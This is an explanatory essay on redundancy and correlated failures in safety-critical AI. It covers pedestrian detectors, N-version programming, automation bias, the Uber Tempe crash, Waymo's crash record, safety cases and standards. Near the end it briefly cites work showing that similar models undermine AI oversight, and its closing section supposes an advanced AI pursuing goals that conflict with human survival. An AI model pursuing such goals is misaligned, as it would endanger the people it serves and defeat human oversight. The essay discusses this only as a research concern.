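Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects somebody. If their misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. Now suppose 5% of each detector's misses have a cause, such as low sun, that makes the other miss too. These shared misses come to 50 in a million. The detectors' other misses coincide by chance about once in a million, so the pair misses about 51 pedestrians in a million.

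The shared misses are common-cause failures, like those of a plant's alarm and automatic trip when both use the same faulty pressure sensor. If each detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, then:

P(both miss) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both miss, per million |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
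| 20% | 201 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

At 5%, the second detector cuts misses about 20-fold instead of 1,000-fold. A third detector blinded by the same causes would lower the number of misses only from 51 to 50, so an engineer would do better to find and remove the shared causes.

A second detector also adds false alarms. If each detector gives one false alarm per 1,000 frames and the car brakes for either, it brakes needlessly about twice as often as it would with one detector. The car could instead brake only when both agree, but it would then fail to brake for any pedestrian that either detector misses.

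### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers once hoped that programs written by separate people to do the same job would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each student's version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

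Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about 10 times as many as we would expect if the programs failed independently, and in two tests eight failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one program from California failed all of the same tests. Some of the shared mistakes were in geometry. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero.

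A second program still helped. By the paper's counts, an average program failed 702 times in a million tests, while an average pair failed together about 13 times, compared with about 0.4 times if the programs had been independent. A second program therefore cut failures about 54-fold, provided the system has a safe response when the two disagree. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turns the signals red in that case.

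The result came from one small problem, and they concluded only that the gain from using multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that engineers should never use them. At the highest reliability levels, measuring the gain may be impossible. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at those levels, because failures are too rare for anyone to observe how often they coincide.

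Interest in the method has revived because language models write code cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. Neither result concerns code, but both are a reason to doubt that programs from two leading models would fail independently.

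### Two networks, one image

A second network that receives the same image can help with errors caused by imperfect training, but not with those caused by an ambiguous image, such as one taken in fog. An identical copy of the first network helps with neither. The main common-cause concern in the digital controls of nuclear plants is software faults present in every identical copy, according to operating experience cited in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026).

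On ImageNet, training a different network did little to change which images were misclassified. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained a series of networks, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the training algorithm or the order of the data. They measured error consistency, which is 0 when two networks err on the same images only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always err on the same ones. It was about 0.7 whatever they changed, and a new architecture had no more effect than random variation in the hardware.

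The networks were right on about 69% of the images. At that accuracy, a consistency of 0.7 means that when one network is wrong, another is also wrong about 79% of the time, compared with 31% if their errors were independent. The team also tested 11 published models of very different kinds. On 11.5% of the images, at least 10 of the 11 were wrong. On images of intermediate difficulty, many of the networks erred almost independently, so a second network helps with those images but rarely with the hardest ones.

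*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports a correlation of nearly 0.60 between the errors of even the most diverse networks tested. If the two pedestrian detectors had that correlation, both would miss the same 600 or so pedestrians in a million, so the second detector would catch only 40% of the pedestrians the first one missed. This is only an illustration, because correlations measured on common errors may not hold for rare ones. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks became less accurate.

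More recent results from simulated driving are somewhat better. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. An error was either a missed object or a detection of something that wasn't there. One network, YOLOv8n, was wrong on 19.4% of objects by itself. The last column below is an estimate, calculated from the paper's figures, of how often both detectors would be wrong if their errors were independent:

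| Pair | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n with two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% |
| YOLOv8n and a newer network from the same family | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, a different design | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD, the best pair | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Adding a network with a different design helped much more than adding a second camera or a close variant of the same network. Even so, five different networks were all wrong on 4.4% of objects. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on only a few hundredths of a percent.

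These figures are also a best case, because they assume the car always uses whichever detector is right. When Nagao and Machida kept every detection from either of two different networks, a standard accuracy score rose from 0.52 to 0.58. With two cameras and one network, it fell to 0.44. But they scored both cameras against what was visible from the central one, which put the second camera at a disadvantage.

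A more drastic option is to use a different kind of algorithm. Li, Sarna and Lin, who work for insurers, found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) that two image networks of the same type made strongly correlated errors, but that their errors correlated only weakly with those of other types of model. They used small training sets and did not try to make the models accurate. An inaccurate second model may err independently and still add little protection, because it misses more.

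### Does a different sensor fail independently?

A different kind of sensor can help when the camera image is ambiguous. For example, radar can still measure the distance to a lorry when the sun has blinded the camera. Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced the company's safe-distance rules, argues that errors from different sensors are approximately independent. Bad weather affects cameras more than radar, while stray metal objects confuse radar more than cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the paper argues that it makes cameras miss real objects and lidar report objects that don't exist.

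The last argument is the weakest, because fog also shortens a lidar's range, so the lidar and the camera can both miss the same car. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that radar and lidar software can both have trouble telling stationary objects from the background, so both may miss a stopped vehicle. It concludes that using different sensing principles reduces common causes of failure without eliminating them, which seems right.

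Some common-cause failures arise after the sensors have collected their data. Sensor fusion combines this data into one picture of the surroundings, which requires knowing exactly where each sensor points and when it took its measurement. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that a calibration fault can shift the data while every sensor still appears healthy. Software that freezes or delays frames can also corrupt the result.

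Extra sensors help on average. In *RAF* (2026), adding lidar to a detector that used a camera and radar raised its score in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. Adding a camera to a lidar and radar detector had mixed results. In one version, it lowered the score for locating objects on a map in two of seven weather conditions, and the score for locating them in three dimensions in five of seven. Snow or water on the lens had made the camera a source of noise. The paper's proposed method gives less weight to unreliable images, which reduced this problem.

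### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla relies on cameras, and in 2021 it stopped fitting radar to new Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the decision by arguing that people drive by sight and that road signs and markings are designed for eyes. He also argues that cameras are cheap, so Tesla can put them in millions of cars and collect data from all of them. Extra sensors, he says, can make a car less safe, because when the radar and camera readings conflict, the software has to select which to use.

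Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes the opposite approach. The company built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone, aiming to combine the two systems in one vehicle. Both sides therefore accept that a car can drive with only cameras, but they disagree about how often it would fail and whether a second system would fail at the same time. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that the two channels should be separate, because fusing all the sensors into one channel provides overlapping views but no independence.

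A second system can add a lot of protection if it fails independently of the first. If each system failed about once in 30,000 hours, independent failures would fall in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 5% of their failures had a common cause, the two systems would fail together about once in 630,000 hours. That is 20 times less often than one system would fail alone, but about 1,600 times more often than if all their failures were independent.

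The *RAF* results give some support to Musk's point about disagreement. But his point is a stronger argument against careless fusion than against a second channel, because a car with two channels can brake when either one detects an obstacle. This does cause more unnecessary braking. A camera-only detector, however, has no direct measurement of distance. In an example from *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025), a detector with a clean camera and no lidar missed several objects because it lacked depth cues.

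For a driverless car that has to operate in glare or fog, a second channel based on radar seems worth its cost. With cameras alone, the car has to recognise when it can't see well enough and slow down or stop, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's software can do that. More sensors would not fix every failure. Waymo's cars have cameras, radar and lidar, and they still drove into closed freeway lanes and passed stopped school buses. Crash statistics don't settle whether cameras alone are enough, because most Teslas have a driver who is supposed to intervene, and the two companies' cars drive on different roads.

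### Why people are poor monitors

People pay less attention when nothing happens, which makes them weaker second detectors than they might seem, given how little human eyes and brains have in common with a camera and a neural network. In Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

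People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

If the tools were a machine's errors, making them 50 times rarer would cut uncaught errors from 3.5% to 0.3% of cases, or about 12-fold. Improving the machine would still be worthwhile, but uncaught errors would fall by less than the drop in its own error rate suggests. A car that makes one dangerous mistake in several hundred hours gives its monitor far fewer errors to catch than either experiment gave its participants.

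A human monitor who notices a problem still needs time to act. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a motorway simulator to take back control at 70 mph. Drivers with nothing else to do took between about 2 and 26 seconds, during which a car travels roughly 60 to 800 metres. The request wasn't urgent, and people react faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not yet know what the hazard is.

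### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a modified Volvo with one human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

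The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it never correctly predicted that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to avoid braking for false alarms, and the software warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

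The operator had been watching a television programme on her phone and had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. She looked up about a second before impact and began to brake after the collision. The safety board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the woman or make the crash less severe.

Uber had removed two other protections. The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched this off whenever its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with this braking on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash.

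The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The operator was clearly at fault, but Uber had made one person's attention the last protection on a long, repetitive drive, even though decades of research had shown how unreliable that attention would be.

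### Following wrong advice

Doctors who read scans usually have more time than a driver, and they look at every case. They can still follow a machine's advice when the evidence contradicts it. This tendency, called automation bias, makes a human's errors depend on the machine's, much as low sun makes two cameras fail together.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured the effect in 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct grade this often:

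| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000. A reader who makes independent errors in a fifth of cases would leave two of those 10 uncorrected. A reader with the inexperienced group's error rate would leave eight. A wrong grade doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, and the correct suggestions at the start may have made the readers too trusting. But real devices are right most of the time, so they probably build the same trust.

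### Losing the skill

A backup also has to stay able to do the job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

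Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If regular use of the software caused the drop, it made the doctors worse at the task they would have to do alone when the software failed.

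The study can't establish that, because nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and something else may have changed between the two periods. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may have searched less carefully once they were used to having help. They would be a weaker backup whether they had lost skill or become less careful.

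### When is a human check useful?

A human check helps only if the person has enough time. A radiologist can look at a scan again, and a plant operator may have several minutes before a slow rise in temperature becomes dangerous. An Uber operator who depended on the software's warning had 0.2 seconds to react. If a hazard develops faster than a person can understand it, the automatic fallback has to work without human help.

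The person also needs information that doesn't come from the machine. A radiologist can record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so the answer can't bias that first opinion, and a plant operator can read a separate gauge. But remote assistants for a robotaxi see the street only through the car's own sensors, so mud covering the camera blocks their view too.

Finally, errors have to be frequent enough to keep the person's attention. Where real errors are rare, an organisation can add artificial ones. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A hospital could do the same with old scans whose diagnosis is known. Adding artificial errors isn't safe in a test car on a public road, so its operator needs short shifts, a second person in the car, and a system that detects when the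 operator stops watching the road.

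## How can anyone show that the whole system is safe enough?

Driving a driverless car a long way and counting its crashes can show how often it has minor ones, which are common, but deaths are so rare that even a dangerous car could finish a long test without one.

Suppose deaths happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then e^(−λ*n*). A tester can rule out any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate still compatible with the record therefore satisfies:

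e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, which gives λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event rate is about 3/*n* after *n* miles with no events. Showing that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the US average, would therefore take about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each averaging 25 mph for 20 hours a day, would need more than 16 years to drive that far. If one death occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running.

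### Simulated miles

A simulator can skip the uneventful miles and run only the dangerous situations. The crash rate is then a sum over those situations:

crashes per mile = Σ *f*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is how often situation *i* occurs per mile, and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the car crashes in it. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle once every million miles, and the simulated car hits the child in two of 1,000 runs. This situation then adds an estimated two crashes per billion miles. Estimating that rate from road driving alone would take billions of miles.

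The sum leaves out any situation that nobody has thought of. It also depends on how much of the car the simulator includes. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in ordinary traffic that sometimes turned dangerous. The estimated crash rate was one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The tests covered only the planning software, which received the true positions of all surrounding objects, so they exposed poor planning but couldn't have revealed a network that misses pedestrians.

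Simulation is more convincing when the situations come from real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of crash that humans have, but weaker evidence about mistakes that only software makes.

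Testing only the learned component gives even less evidence that the whole car is safe. Zheng and colleagues write that testing based mainly on accuracy, varied inputs or neural coverage (how much of a network's internal activity the tests trigger) provides limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

### Do old miles count after an update?

Miles driven before a software update tested a different version of the car. In late 2025, Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so a release that stayed in service for six weeks would cover about 12 million. If it had no serious-injury crashes in that time, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.25 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21, so even this record couldn't show, at that confidence level, that the release was better than an average driver.

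Counting more frequent outcomes gives an answer sooner. Average drivers would have about 19 crashes with an airbag deployment in 12 million miles, so a much higher or lower rate would be noticeable over that distance.

After each update, the maker has to explain which of the old evidence still applies. Discarding all of it would be too strict, since a new map of Phoenix doesn't affect the brakes, but small changes can have unexpected effects, as the software release behind Waymo's school-bus violations showed. The National Academies note that most safety standards already require retesting and recertification after a change, and that these rules will have to expand to cover retrained models.

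### Waymo against human drivers

Most of the evidence from public roads is about Waymo's cars, because few other companies publish their driverless mileage. The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. Waymo did this research itself. The benchmark was the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle.

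Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with airbag deployments and with suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts for the first three outcomes below come from its published percentages and differences:

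| Crashes with | Waymo | Average drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The first row depends on only three crashes. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. A few missing reports could double the count, but the reduction would still be about 90%.

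The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, used a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same urban areas (rate ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The paper is still in peer review at a journal.

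The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human one, but only two crashes happened there. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance (interval for the ratio 0.35 to 1.03).

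### How good is the comparison?

Critics can fairly object that Waymo did much of this research itself. The IIHS study helps because its researchers had no stake in Waymo's success and also found a large reduction. But Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, so the study isn't fully independent.

Those descriptions can mislead a reader. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven that way. People may read more carefully, but they would be reading the same slanted accounts. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to study rear-end crashes severe enough to cause injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. In these crashes, driverless cars struck other vehicles about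 0.12 times as often as other vehicles struck them (interval 0.05 to 0.23). For human drivers, the ratio was 1. This supports the finding that driverless cars rarely run into the car ahead.

The result also depends on which crashes are counted. Teoh and colleagues think their count is conservative, because only 68% of the crashes they judged reportable, and 42% of the borderline ones, showed signs of police involvement. But 16% of the crashes they judged too minor to report also showed such signs, and there were far more of those. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, about 83 of their crashes involved the police, rather than the 64 counted. Waymo's crash rate would then be 59% below the human rate instead of 68%. That is still a large reduction, but the published interval doesn't include this uncertainty.

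Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. Waymo's benchmark corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. The IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes without making such a correction, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Another objection is that an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. Jang found that 66% of human drivers' crashes and 28% of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury. When the driverless car had somebody in it, the figure was 44%, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone, inside or outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty.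 The airbag point is strong, because crashes with an airbag deployment fell by as much as those with injuries.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a comparison with how people actually drive, but accept that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo says nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so it can't calculate their crash rate. But it cites an insurance claims study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

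We can't conclude much from these results about other places or companies. Both Waymo's figures and the IIHS study exclude freeways. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars also drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which seems right. He adds that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location.

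Waymo's fatal crash rate remains uncertain even after 271 million miles. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by luck, so the difference wouldn't meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. For this reason, Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately.

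### A good average and a repeated mistake

A car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly. Suppose it meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles and illegally passes one in 50. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, it would illegally pass more than 500. If one violation in 1,000 injured a child, we would expect about half an injury, which nobody would notice among the 183 injury crashes in the table. If human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 500, the car would endanger those children 10 times as often as they do.

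Most such mistakes cause no crash, so the comparison doesn't include them. It also excludes freeways, so it would leave out a crash in a closed freeway lane.

The average is the right figure for estimating how many injuries a fleet prevents today, but it doesn't excuse a defect that the company knows about and could fix. Every car in the fleet has the defect, so violations increase as the company adds cars. Waymo says that before each release it uses a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It doesn't claim that its crash comparison shows that they are.

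### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), regulations and standards for nuclear power, medical devices and air traffic control already require safety cases. Some developers of advanced AI models have since borrowed the idea.

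The top claim might be that a car stops wherever a stop sign requires it, on the roads where its maker intends it to drive. Engineers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car recognises signs early enough and that its brakes respond. They also have to explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the top one. Each smaller claim must ultimately be supported by evidence, such as a test result. Engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which also shows the assumptions. If the case assumes that road crews keep signs clear of branches, it doesn't hold on a street where they don't.

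Paterson and colleagues at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the safety case that covers a learned component. Their example is a network that finds road signs in camera images. The six stages below follow that example, with illustrative numbers for a car travelling at 15 m/s.

1. **Scope.** The team works out how the detector could contribute to a hazard. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. If it finds a real sign but places it on the wrong road, the car may stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.
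2. **Requirements.** The team turns the car's safety requirement into one for the network. With gentle braking at 3 m/s² and a half-second delay, the car needs 45 m to stop. The network therefore has to recognise the sign at least 45 m away, and might be allowed to fail on one approach in 10,000. It also has to cope with low sun, dirt and tilted signs.
3. **Data.** The team specifies which images it needs for training and testing, including enough tilted signs and enough low sun, and checks that the images meet the specification.
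4. **Training.** The developers choose a network and justify the choice. A larger one may be more accurate, but if it takes 0.2 seconds longer, the car travels another 3 m before braking.
5. **Verification.** Testers try the network on images it has never seen. By the rule of three, a limit of one failure in 10,000 requires about 30,000 separate approaches without a miss. If the network fails in low sun, the team returns to the requirements and the data.
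6. **Deployment.** The team puts the network in the car and checks that the car still meets the original safety requirement. Later software keeps a list of objects with limited space, so it could discard a sign that the network had recognised correctly.

The order makes gaps easier to find, because a reviewer can trace the 45 m limit back to the car's braking distance and forward to the test images. This partly replaces the written specification that a learned component lacks. But AMLAS can't show that the team listed every important condition. Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples before release, rather than large language models.

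### Looking for unsafe interactions

In many accidents, every part does what its designers intended. Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for ways such accidents could happen. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with 27 missile programs, developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, which commands each controller can give and what feedback it gets.

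Next, they consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. For a car that pulls over after a collision, the results might be:

| What the software does | Possible hazard |
|---|---|
| Doesn't pull over | The car stays in a fast lane and a lorry hits it |
| Pulls over | The car drags somebody who is underneath it |
| Pulls over too early or too late | The car moves before remote staff have seen the camera images |
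| Stops too soon or continues too long | The car blocks a lane, or drives past a safe place to stop |

Finally, the analysts ask why the software might do each of these things. In the case of the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian, an STPA team could have written down that the car must not move while a person may be underneath, and then asked how the car would detect that someone might be there. The team wouldn't have needed to predict the particular errors that led to the dragging.

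STPA suits learned components because analysts can study the effect of a wrong output without knowing why the network produced it. It doesn't estimate how often the output will be wrong, so the statistical tests are still needed. A team that leaves remote staff or emergency crews out of its diagram will also miss the hazards that involve them.

### What do the standards ask for?

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole system. It lists many hazards and common oversights, and the maker has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test. The maker also has to arrange an independent assessment and choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show if a claim in the safety case were false. For the claim that a car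 stops for school buses, a good indicator would be the number of violations per 1,000 stopped buses.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends two car standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on functional insufficiencies. Car makers that follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, control the quality of its data, analyse its possible errors, and write an assurance argument. They also monitor the component after release.

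ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), an international review of AI in functional safety, applies to all industries. It divides AI technologies into those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional measures, and those for which no known measures are sufficient. It separately grades how the system uses the AI, since a network that triggers an emergency shutdown needs much stronger evidence than one that can't affect any safety function. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

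Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The National Academies point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration gets involved early in the design of an aircraft's safety systems, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration usually gets involved near the end of a car's development. They want regulators to rely less on investigating accidents and more on manufacturers showing that a system is safe before it is widely used. The FDA already clears AI-enabled medical devices before they are sold, though often without a trial on patients.

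### What does EU law require, and when?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, suitable training data, technical documentation, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. The EU has postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to two later dates:

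- **2 December 2027**, for the uses that the Act lists itself. These include safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- **2 August 2028**, for high-risk AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

The Machinery Regulation applies earlier, from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This clearly covers a component that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers the more common kind, a network whose parameters stay fixed after training.

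For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to vehicle law. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, requires the maker to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible criterion. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 600 million miles at an average of 20 mph. A maker seeking approval for a new car therefore has to rely largely on simulation, analysis and argument.

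### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Leveson is also a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this.

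Learned components make it easier to give in to this bias, because the developer usually chooses the test images, the conditions and the threshold for success. The developer can then report high accuracy without testing any difficult cases.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for dangers. Some engineers add possible objections to the safety argument and don't accept a claim until somebody has answered the objections to it. For the road-sign detector, one objection would be that the software that uses its output might discard the sign. The independent assessors that UL 4600 requires can also raise objections, as could the review boards that the National Academies propose, which are modelled on those that approve research on human subjects.

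These measures help only if the reviewers can refuse approval and don't depend on the developer for their next contract. Even then, the reviewers may share the developer's assumptions. A company can reduce this problem by stating in advance which results would prove it wrong. Before releasing its school-bus update, for example, Waymo could have published the highest violation rate it expected per 1,000 stopped buses. Regulators could have compared the actual rate with that figure.

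## Why do some existential-risk researchers call this work secondary?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some researchers think future AI systems pose such a risk, because a system much more capable than people might pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Compared with that risk, a mistake such as a self-driving car wrongly passing a school bus can seem minor.

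Few existential-risk researchers say outright that this work is secondary. Karnofsky comes closest in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he explained in 2016 why the Open Philanthropy Project, a US grant-maker, would make AI risk a major priority. He listed autonomous vehicles among developments that "could be very important", but thought most of the importance came from "the enormously high-stakes possibility of transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

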